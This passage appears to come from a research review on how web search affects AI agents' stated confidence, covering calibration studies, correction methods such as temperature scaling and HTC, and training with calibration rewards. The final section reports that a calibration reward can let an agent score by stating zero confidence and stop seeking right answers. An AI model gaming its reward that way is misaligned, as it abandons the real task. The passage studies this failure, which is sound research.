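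The same reasoning makes the code results look less encouraging. On MATH-500, the interpreter lowered the untrained model's confidence in its wrong answers by about 6 points and its accuracy by 15 points. The model's overconfidence probably grew, from about 34 points to about 43. These are inferences from the published averages, but they show that confidence in wrong answers can fall while overall calibration gets worse.

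### A study whose figures don't add up

Kale (2025) reports in *Look It Up* that search worsened calibration error. The August 2026 version of the study covers four commercial models with built-in web search. Each model answered 783 questions about facts tied to a date, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996, once with search off and once with up to two searches allowed. It gave its confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1.

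Search made the models much more accurate. GPT-5-mini improved from 52.3% to 84.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 41.4% to 74.7%. But ECE rose for all four models, and Kale concludes that search made them systematically overconfident.

| Model | ECE without search | ECE with search | Brier score with search | Share of wrong answers with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.154 |
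| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.093 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.132 |

The last column shows the most overconfident each model can be on average. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time and can't state more than 100% confidence, so it can't be more than 9.3 points overconfident on average. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE can't exceed 0.093 either, but Kale reports 0.17. At least 0.077 of that would have to come from underconfidence, which contradicts Kale's conclusion. The ECEs reported for the other three models also exceed their limits, although Claude Haiku 4.5's does so by less than 0.01. The same limit applies to the Brier score of an agent that is overconfident at every level, and all four reported scores are well above it.

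Perhaps the calibration scores cover only the questions on which a model chose to search. Kale counts those questions separately, and the models had higher error rates on them (20% for GPT-5, for example). Using only these questions would make the ECE possible for three of the four models, but the Brier scores would still be too high for all four.

The counts also conflict with the accuracy figures. They show 131 wrong answers by GPT-5 after a search, but 90.7% accuracy on 783 questions leaves only 73 wrong answers in total. The counts for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same problem. Kale doesn't state which answers the calibration scores cover, so the source of the mistake is unclear. Calibration may still have worsened with search, but these figures are weak evidence for it and can't show by how much.

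Kale also tested the models on 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training. GPT-5-mini was right on 84% of the questions where it searched once and 68% of those where it searched twice. The gap probably reflects harder questions rather than errors caused by the second search, because models are more likely to search again when the first results are poor. A calibrated agent should usually be less confident after needing a second search, but Kale didn't record the models' confidence on these questions.

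### The same questions with a better retriever

The BrowseComp-Plus results are more reliable because the agents searched a fixed collection of documents. Chen and colleagues tested nine models on the same 830 questions closed-book, with the keyword retriever BM25, and with a better neural retriever. The table shows the RMS calibration error in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Closed-book | BM25 | Neural retriever |
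|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.6 (26.2%) | 13.5 (55.9%) | 9.1 (70.1%) |
| o3 | 14.1 (19.5%) | 12.6 (49.3%) | 16.8 (63.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.8 (3.9%) | 69.0 (14.6%) | 54.7 (35.4%) |
| Opus 4 | 12.0 (2.4%) | 22.0 (15.5%) | 12.8 (36.1%) |
| Sonnet 4 | 40.9 (1.7%) | 29.8 (14.3%) | 24.5 (36.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7 (7.5%) | 51.6 (19.0%) | 44.1 (28.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 (3.1%) | 29.3 (15.5%) | 21.6 (33.0%) |
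| gpt-oss-120B | 48.9 (3.1%) | 46.5 (28.7%) | 40.3 (42.9%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 (1.0%) | 57.4 (3.5%) | 59.8 (10.4%) |

With the neural retriever, seven of the nine models had a lower calibration error than they had closed-book. The exceptions were o3 and Opus 4, whose errors rose by 2.7 and 0.8 points. Increases this small could be due to chance, but Opus 4's 10-point increase with BM25 is too large for that.

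Opus 4's results show how search can create overconfidence. Its closed-book confidence averaged at most 14%, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the RMS calibration error. That low confidence evidently reflected its inability to answer most of the questions. With BM25, it got 15.5% right but its calibration error almost doubled, probably because the search results raised its confidence more than they justified. With the neural retriever, its average confidence was at least 23%, but it was right 36% of the time.

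Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, became less confident and more accurate when it searched. Its closed-book error of 79 points implies that its confidence averaged at least about 60%. With BM25, its confidence averaged at most 45%, even though it got five times as many answers right. Its confidence may have fallen because poor search results indicated that the questions were hard, which is how a calibrated agent should respond.

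Better access to evidence doesn't always reduce overconfidence, though. The tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 8 points, but the model's calibration error stayed between 54 and 55. Its confidence seems to have risen about as much as its accuracy.

### Useful rankings, inflated numbers

The agents in *BrowseConf* stated far too much confidence on the original BrowseComp questions, but their more confident answers were right much more often than their less confident ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 was more accurate than gpt-oss-120b on answers with 90–94% stated confidence, but it was still overconfident by about 37 percentage points or more. A developer could still use these scores to tell which answers most need another attempt, as *BrowseConf* does.

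These results don't show that search caused the overconfidence, because the models didn't also answer the same questions without search. The instruction to assume that every question has an answer may also have contributed.

Matsnev found a similar pattern in agents doing other tasks. Three ways of asking for confidence all gave numbers above the actual success rate, but the numbers were useful for ranking. Matsnev's explanation is that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to instead of criticizing it. If so, some of a search agent's overconfidence may come from choosing an answer, whatever the search results contain.

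### When extra pages raise confidence

If agents treat the mere presence of search results as support, then even useless pages should make them more confident. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of similar size, a passage that supported the right answer. In some runs, they added two more passages of one of three kinds:

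| Added passages | Average confidence | Calibration and discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the question | Rose | Both became worse |
| On topic, but not enough to answer it | Rose | Both became worse |
| Supporting a wrong answer | Stayed about the same | Both became worse, with the largest rise in ECE |

An irrelevant passage is about equally likely to turn up whether the answer is right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule it should leave confidence unchanged. But the models became more confident, and their confidence became less informative, with AUROC falling by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model.

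When given passages that supported a wrong answer, the models tended to pick one answer and state about the same confidence as before. Their confidence should have dropped, because they had no sure way to determine which source was correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model.

This is the most direct evidence that extra text can inflate confidence, since the passage with the right answer was included every time. But both models were small and didn't choose their own queries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the unhelpful passages. A stronger agent might notice that a page is irrelevant and search again.

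Real searches also return reliable pages that answer a different question. In one of Kale's examples, the question asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO", leaving out the year, and answered Renata Avila, citing Wikipedia. The right answer was Pavel Richter. This kind of mistake is harder to notice because the search gives no error message and the page may be accurate about the present.

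An agent therefore has to judge whether the pages it retrieved contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) studied this kind of sufficiency in systems that answer from retrieved documents. Models often gave wrong answers even when the documents were sufficient. They also gave many right answers when the documents were insufficient, which can happen if a model fills the gap from its training or guesses correctly.

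Confidence that an answer is right should therefore differ from confidence that the pages are sufficient. Suppose an agent is right 85% of the time with sufficient pages and 35% of the time without them. If it is 60% sure that its current pages are sufficient, its confidence in the answer should be

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.65

Treating sufficient pages as proof would give too much confidence, and treating insufficient pages as proof of error would give too little.

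### Why the studies disagree

Xuan and colleagues' results conflict with Chen and colleagues' in large part because the two studies measured confidence on different sets of answers. Xuan and colleagues' pilot study looked only at questions the agent still got wrong after searching, so its confidence measure left out the answers that searching corrected. Chen and colleagues measured calibration on all the answers. Search can make an agent more confident in its remaining errors while bringing its overall confidence closer to its accuracy.

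The difficulty of the questions limits how overconfident an agent can be. On questions as hard as those in BrowseComp-Plus, a model answering without search can be so overconfident that search greatly reduces its overconfidence just by finding answers. If a model answers 90% of the questions on an easier test correctly without search, its average overconfidence is at most 10 points, which leaves search little room to reduce it.

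Liu and colleagues' results show the size of this effect when the model and retriever stay the same. Qwen2.5-7B with BM25 had an ECE of 0.19 on StrategyQA, where the questions are yes-or-no and a guess has a good chance of being right, and 0.65 on Bamboogle, where the questions are open. Anyone comparing one study's agent on easy questions with another's on hard ones could mistake this difference for an effect of search.

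A weak retriever can leave an agent with many plausible pages but no answer. Opus 4's calibration worsened with BM25 and recovered with the neural retriever. Xuan and colleagues' two larger agents, like their smallest, had lower calibration error and gave far more right answers with live web search. ECE fell from 0.441 to 0.204 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.287 to 0.140 for Qwen3-4B.

Models also start from different levels of confidence. Opus 4 was very unsure of its closed-book answers to the BrowseComp-Plus questions, so search could make it overconfident, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was already extremely overconfident before searching. Models also differ in how well they use additional information. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over successive checkpoints of coding tasks, GPT's stayed around 0.53, and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52,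 which left its confidence almost useless for picking out successful runs.

Whether search helps can also depend on the subject of the question. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, search improved forecasts about the economy and sports but was often neutral or harmful for those about politics and about science and technology. This may be because public web pages are more informative about some kinds of events than others.

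The evidence suggests that search often makes agents more confident in their wrong answers, especially when it returns plausible but unhelpful pages, but also often raises accuracy enough to improve overall calibration. Given the differences above, a general claim that "search causes overconfidence" is too strong. An agent whose calibration improves with search can still be much too confident. With the better retriever, GPT-4.1's calibration error fell by 19 points but was still 55.

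### Real sources behind unsupported claims

Search may also make errors harder for people to see. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on longer answers that had to cite sources. They used 950 starting questions on law, academic research, medical guidelines and coding, each with two follow-ups. They had a language model check whether each cited source existed and supported the claim. For coding, they checked whole responses for invented packages and functions.

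The table gives the share of claims, or of whole responses for coding, that failed these checks.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
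| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced the average failure rate of both models, but each did slightly worse with search in one subject. A claim failed if the check found no adequate support for it, so some failed claims may still be true.

Search prevented most invented sources but left many claims unsupported. On the research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 73.8% to 51.6%. About half of its claims with a real reference still failed the content check. Opus 4.5 had a similar share of bad references (7.0%) but less unsupported content (29.5%).

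For example, one claim cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper says the answers should not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

On a sample of more than 120 research claims, the automatic checks agreed with two human annotators' shared judgments 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% about content. The models had trouble opening PDF files, so part of the problem was access to the full text. GPT-5.2 Thinking cited research papers more often than Opus 4.5, which relied more on encyclopedic sources, and this may explain some of the difference between them.

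Fan and colleagues didn't ask for confidence scores, so their results can't show whether search changed calibration. But a claim stated as fact with a real citation looks trustworthy. If an agent also takes the existence of a relevant source as proof, it will be overconfident about the kind of error that remains after searching.

The risk of overconfidence may be particularly high for obscure topics. In a separate test of short questions, the models declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model learns nothing about an invented work in training, but learns just enough about an obscure one to guess. Partial search results could also lead an agent to guess.

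### What is known about newer models

There is little evidence on whether the best models of late 2026 have the same problem, partly because developers rarely publish calibration scores. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. These results show that the model is more willing to answer, but they don't measure how confident it is or how search affects its confidence.

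Scale AI's official leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam includes calibration errors but focuses on models without tools, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Copies of the exam are online, so comparing an agent's calibration with and without search would also partly measure the effect of leaked answers.

The available results for newer models differ because they concern different tasks. GPT-5.5 had a large calibration error on the Korean browsing questions, but without a closed-book run on the same questions, it is unclear how much of that error came from search. On Wang, Wang and Deng's forecasting questions, search improved the calibration of almost every model, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had far lower calibration errors than most 2025 agents had on BrowseComp-Plus. But good calibration on forecasts may not carry over to finding obscure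 facts, so the newer models may still be overconfident when a search goes wrong.

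## Can an agent's confidence be corrected without retraining it?

A developer can correct an agent's confidence without changing the model, either by rescaling its stated confidence using past results or by using a different signal, such as how often repeated runs give the same answer. Rescaling can remove overconfidence, but it can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A new signal can, but it usually requires more computation or access to the model's internal numbers. Either correction can fail when new questions differ from the old ones.

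### Asking for more caution

The easiest thing to try is a different prompt. Matsnev prompted agents to state their confidence at each step and explain what concerned them, what information might be missing and which alternatives they had considered. GPT-5.1 remained overconfident with every version of the prompt on all five sets of tasks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, asked agents that could search and run code to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.454 and the AUROC was 0.593. The stated confidence was far too high, but it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones slightly better than chance.

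Even the ranking of runs by confidence may reflect little self-knowledge. Matsnev multiplied the confidence from all the steps of each ALFWorld run, and the product separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Using one divided by the number of steps, which ignores confidence, gave 0.96 to 0.99. The average success rate was also lower with longer prompts about uncertainty, at 27.0% compared with 28.6%, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

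Even if a prompt made an agent more cautious, it would lower the agent's stated confidence by an unpredictable amount. Past results can show how large the correction should be.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects every confidence value with a single number, the temperature *T*. It converts the stated confidence *p* to log-odds, divides by *T*, and converts the result back to a probability:

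corrected log-odds = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *T*

A temperature *T* above 1 moves every confidence value towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. To choose *T*, the developer tries different temperatures on past answers and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule that penalizes an agent more when it gave less probability to what happened.

The table shows the effect of two temperatures on the overconfident agent from the earlier 100-answer example. The best-fitting temperature is about 5.9. The last column uses isotonic regression, a more flexible method explained below.

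| Stated confidence | Share right | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 5.9 | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 88% | 62% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% | 72% | 56% | 40% |
| 30% | 10% | 36% | 46% | 10% |
| ECE: 0.32 | | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 |

Temperature scaling corrects this agent poorly, even at the best temperature. It raises the confidence of answers stated with 30% confidence, which were already overconfident. It also can't bring the answers stated with 80% confidence below 50%, although most of them are wrong. A common variant called Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which lets the corrected values cross 50%.

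Xuan and colleagues used temperature scaling as a baseline for their search agents, but set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it to past answers. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, ECE fell only from 0.528 to 0.500. The largest reduction across three models and three question sets was 0.072. Small reductions are expected because a temperature of 1.5 lowers 97% confidence only to 91% and leaves 100% unchanged. A much higher temperature could have brought the agent's confidence closer to its 43% accuracy, so these results don't rule out rescaling.

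### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that answers with higher stated confidence are at least as likely to be right. It works as follows:

1. Sort past answers by stated confidence and calculate the share right at each value.
2. Look for neighboring values where the share right falls as confidence rises.
3. Pool those values and give them their combined share right.
4. Repeat until the share right never falls, then use the results to look up the corrected confidence for new answers.

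Suppose an agent was right on 12 of 20 answers at 80% confidence but only 10 of 20 at 90%. The method pools the 40 answers and changes both confidence levels to 22/40, or 55%.

Isotonic regression can correct extreme miscalibration. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) asked a model how confident it was that it could answer questions about obscure facts, taken from the PopQA dataset, without retrieving anything. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029. The model then used the corrected confidence in deciding whether to search.

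We can learn little from the result about confidence after a search, because the study used the same estimate of it for every question. A low ECE also doesn't show that the corrected confidence was higher for easy questions than for hard ones.

Temperature scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it can't change AUROC. Xuan and colleagues' agent had an AUROC of 0.600 before and after scaling. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it can give answers with different confidences the same value, but it adds no information about individual answers.

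Isotonic regression needs more labeled data (past answers that someone has marked right or wrong) than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling estimates one number from all the answers together, while isotonic regression estimates the share of correct answers in each pooled group, so every group needs enough answers of its own. A developer with only a hundred labeled answers is therefore usually better off with temperature or Platt scaling. With any of these methods, the developer has to test the correction on answers that were not used to fit it.

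### Agreement among repeated runs

Better discrimination between right and wrong answers requires information that the agent's stated confidence lacks. One candidate is self-consistency, which *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) computes as the share of sampled answers that match the main answer. If six of eight sampled answers give the same poem title as the main answer, self-consistency is 75%.

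Repeating a long search takes a lot of compute. An agent that makes 50 searches per run makes 400 in eight runs. Sampling several final answers from one run's pages requires only that run's 50 searches, but it only tests whether the model reads those pages consistently. It can't show whether another search would have found different pages.

Full runs can also agree on a wrong answer. If the fan site with the missing book is the top search result, all eight runs may open it and count to the same wrong poem. Their agreement is then 100%, but they provide little more evidence than one run. Using different search engines or differently worded queries would make the runs more independent.

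Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, ran five models eight times on questions from four search benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi DeepResearch was right in 51.6% of runs. Its most common answer was right for 62.0% of questions, and at least one run was right for 74.2%. So on about 12% of questions, at least one run found the right answer but the most common answer was wrong.

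Models can give consistent answers for reasons unrelated to search. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which models answered each question 50 times without searching. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but about as accurate. The result shows that a more consistent model is not necessarily more reliable, although both models are old and the questions offered only four choices.

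Agreement between answers can even hide a lack of evidence. In *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), when the retrieved passages were insufficient, a model gave almost the same answer three times, with an agreement score of about 0.98. It was repeating what it remembered from training.

An agreement score can rank a model's answers well without helping to correct them. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) resampled a small model's answers whenever they changed too often under reworded prompts. The agreement score had an AUROC of 0.990, but resampling changed no task's outcome and took more than four times as many model calls. When a resampled answer replaces a wrong one, it may be wrong too.

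### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token it generates. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over the final answer, or over the whole run, gives a confidence signal with almost no extra computation. However, many commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

Search creates a problem for this signal. When a model copies a name from a page, each token of the name is highly probable because the name is already in the model's context. The high probability is evidence that the model is copying accurately, but not that the page is right. Kook and colleagues call this copy inflation. In Tongyi DeepResearch's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, the average log-probability of copied tokens was 0.50 higher than that of other tokens, which makes them about 1.65 times as probable. The median run copied 93% of its content tokens from retrieved documents.

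DeepConf, a method that scores each run by its least certain stretch of text, had trouble identifying questions that every run got wrong. Its average score on those questions was still 87% of its highest average score. The scores still helped separate right runs from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.837.

Kook and colleagues did better with a simpler signal, the share of words in the final answer and its explanation that also appear in the best-matching retrieved document. Its AUROC was 0.908. Weighting the eight runs' votes by this share gave 71.1% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for DeepConf. In many of their other comparisons, the gain was only one or two questions out of 150.

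Word overlap measures whether a source supports the answer, so it can't detect a false source. An agent that copies the thirteenth title correctly from the wrong book gets a high score. Like agreement, the overlap score isn't a probability, and it needs rescaling against past results before a user can read it as one.

### A second model as judge

A second model can act as a judge, reading the question, the answer and the agent's pages to estimate whether the answer is right. This takes one extra model call if the judge reads only the pages the agent cites, but a judge that does its own searches may take as much computation as another run of the agent.

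A developer can use Bayes' rule to turn the judge's verdict into a probability. Suppose 39% of an agent's answers are right, and the judge approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Then a rejected answer has a 10% chance of being right and an approved one has a 59% chance, so an agent that treated approval as proof would be badly overconfident.

A judge that sees only the pages the agent found can detect that the agent miscounted a table of contents, but probably not that a bibliography leaves out a book. A judge that also runs its own search could find the missing book, unless it finds the same faulty page.

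A judge from another company isn't fully independent either. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Using a model to judge its own answers is cheaper, but the judge then shares even more of the model's errors. On 50 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini's judgments of its own answers correlated with correctness at 0.19, compared with 0.31 for agreement, but 50 questions are too few to show which is better.

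### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

The signals described so far reduce a search to one number. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) introduces Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which combines many measurements from the whole run.

HTC starts with the token probabilities from every step and calculates 48 features in four families:

| Family | Features | What they measure | Example |
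|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How token probabilities change between steps | Largest drop from one step to the next |
| Position | 14 | The first and last steps | Average probability in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | Variation within a step | How widely token probabilities vary |
| Structure | 5 | The length and shape of the run | Average number of tokens per step |

A logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum from log-odds to a probability. The weights come from past runs marked right or wrong. One version, HTC-Full, keeps all 48 features but discourages large weights. HTC-Reduced also sets many weights to zero, and on average it kept between 5 and 23 features, depending on the benchmark.

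Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks, with up to 500 questions from each. Three cover factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four cover mathematics, science and other academic subjects (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), and GAIA covers general assistant tasks that involve tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers against the key, and people who checked a sample agreed with 90–95% of its judgments. The table gives the ECE, with AUROC in brackets, for three of the benchmarks.

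| Confidence signal | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 (0.655) | 0.454 (0.593) | 0.656 (0.614) |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101 (0.699) | 0.424 (0.614) | 0.686 (0.604) |
| The same, with fitted temperature | 0.071 (0.698) | 0.139 (0.610) | 0.436 (0.628) |
| HTC-Reduced | 0.068 (0.752) | 0.102 (0.706) | 0.031 (0.644) |

A single temperature can't change AUROC, so the small differences between the second and third rows must come from how the study fitted or combined its results.

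On SimpleQA and GPQA, fitting a temperature accounts for most of the improvement in ECE, and HTC's main advantage is better discrimination. The comparison with stated confidence is less fair, because HTC was trained on labeled answers and the stated confidence was not rescaled. Isotonic regression on stated confidence would have been a useful baseline.

HTC's very low ECE on HLE is less impressive than it looks. Judging from the reported scores, the agent answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. Giving every answer 10% confidence would produce a Brier score of about 0.09, which is about what HTC-Reduced scored (0.090). HTC mostly learned that the agent's answers on HLE are usually wrong. Temperature scaling couldn't make the same correction, because it can't lower confidence from above 50% to 10%.

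The weights give some idea of which features predict failure. The most informative feature most often came from the first or last step, but no feature dominated across benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, the five structure features alone had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Pooling inflates both figures, because identifying the runs from a hard benchmark is enough to predict many failures.

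HTC adds almost no computation and needs fairly little labeled data. With 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, it gave steadier results than neural networks did. But it needs token probabilities from every step, and copied text can inflate these. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether this distorts the features.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) independently tested HTC on small coding agents. In all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of task, HTC had a higher AUROC than rescaled token probabilities, but the rescaled probabilities had a lower ECE in five. In one case, the rescaled probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated (ECE 0.002) but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.520).

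Mammen and colleagues got better results still by averaging the model's internal activations at each action and training a logistic regression on them. Either this method or a related one that tracks how the activations change had the highest AUROC in each of the nine cases. The method requires access to the model's internals and has not been tested on search agents.

### When the questions or the web change

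A correction learned from past answers can fail when the agent's accuracy changes but its confidence doesn't. Xuan and colleagues' smallest agent, for example, was about equally confident with the old copy of Wikipedia and the live web, but 35% of its answers were right with Wikipedia and 76% with the live web. A correction learned on Wikipedia would turn its usual 96% confidence into 35%, which is 41 points too low for the live web. New question topics, a changed search index or a new version of the model could cause similar errors.

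HTC has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and applied it to another without further training. The table compares HTC-Reduced with a version trained on the target benchmark.

| Trained on → used on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
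| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Transfer worked well between SimpleQA and HotpotQA, which both contain factual questions. From MMLU-Pro to HLE, the ranking stayed as good but the probabilities were far too high. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to different patterns of reasoning. Since AUROC was unchanged, a simpler explanation may be that the agent gets far fewer HLE questions right. If so, a modest number of labeled HLE answers would be enough to correct the probabilities. From SimpleQA to GPQA, the ranking also got worse, so rescaling alone would not be enough.

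Training on more varied questions may help, but the evidence for a general-purpose correction is weak. A version of HTC trained on the other seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA. But its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686), and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from giving every answer 50% confidence. The test included only 165 GAIA questions, so even a perfectly calibrated method could have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance if its answers were spread evenly over ten groups.

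### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs a score for how poorly an answer fits the agent's evidence. For a search agent, the score could be one minus the share of runs that gave the answer.

The developer first calculates the score of the right answer to each of *n* past questions. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on discussions among several agents, defines the cutoff as the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up and *α* is the accepted error rate. With 99 past questions and *α* = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.75 and the agent runs eight times per question, the set for a new question contains every answer that at least two runs gave.

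The guarantee doesn't require the scores to be calibrated, but poor scores produce large sets. For about 26% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, none of Tongyi DeepResearch's eight runs found the right answer. The cutoff for a 90% guarantee would then be 1, and the set would have to include every possible answer. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so coverage could be much lower than 90% on obscure topics and higher on easy ones.

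The method assumes that the past and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any pattern of scores. Steps within one search can depend on each other without breaking this assumption, because each question contributes a single score. Changes between searches can break the assumption. If a useful archive goes offline after the developer sets the cutoff, right answers will appear in fewer runs than before, and the sets will contain the right answer less than 90% of the time. The developer can use recent labeled questions to detect the drop and set a new cutoff, but the guarantee for the next question still assumes the web hasn't changed again.

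## Can agents be trained to state accurate confidence?

Training can make an agent's stated confidence much more accurate, at least in small models that answer short questions. The usual method rewards right answers and penalizes inaccurate confidence. In the best results, this cut calibration error by about 90% with almost no loss of accuracy. Search agents have improved less, and one version of the penalty halved an agent's accuracy. Unlike rescaling, training can also make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

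### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each practice question several times, a grader scores every attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely. With an outcome reward, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, regardless of how confident the agent said it was.

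Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier score from the outcome reward. If *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A right answer given with confidence *q* scores 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one scores −*q*². At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 20% confidence, the scores are 0.36 and −0.04.

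Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is then

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

As with the Brier score alone, the agent does best by stating *q* = *p*. This gives an expected reward of *p*², which grows with *p*, so the agent also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right can earn 0.36 on average, and one with a 50% chance only 0.25.

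Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. The model was given eight passages with each HotpotQA question and didn't search for more. In two thirds of the training questions, one or both of the necessary passages were missing. The table compares RLCR with an outcome reward, and with a second model that learned to predict when the outcome-trained model was right. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets covering general knowledge, science and mathematics.

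| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE (AUROC) | Accuracy on other sets | ECE (AUROC) on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 (0.50) | 53.9% | 0.46 (0.50) |
| Outcome reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 (0.66) | 53.9% | 0.24 (0.58) |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 (0.69) | 56.2% | 0.21 (0.68) |

RLCR lowered the model's confidence and made it informative. The outcome-trained model gave nearly every answer more than 90% confidence, while the RLCR model used the whole scale. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model's calibration error was still 0.21, and its confidence in contradictory answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

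The RLCR model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward mattered more than the analysis. Prompting the outcome-trained model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. The improvement also depended on the starting model. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

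### How an agent can get stuck at zero

Under RLCR, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one, where *q* is the agent's stated confidence. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence, 0.1 at 5% and 0 at 0%, whereas with an outcome reward the difference is always 1. Under RLCR, an agent that states 0% on every question scores 0 whether its answers are right or wrong, so it has no reason to look for the right ones.

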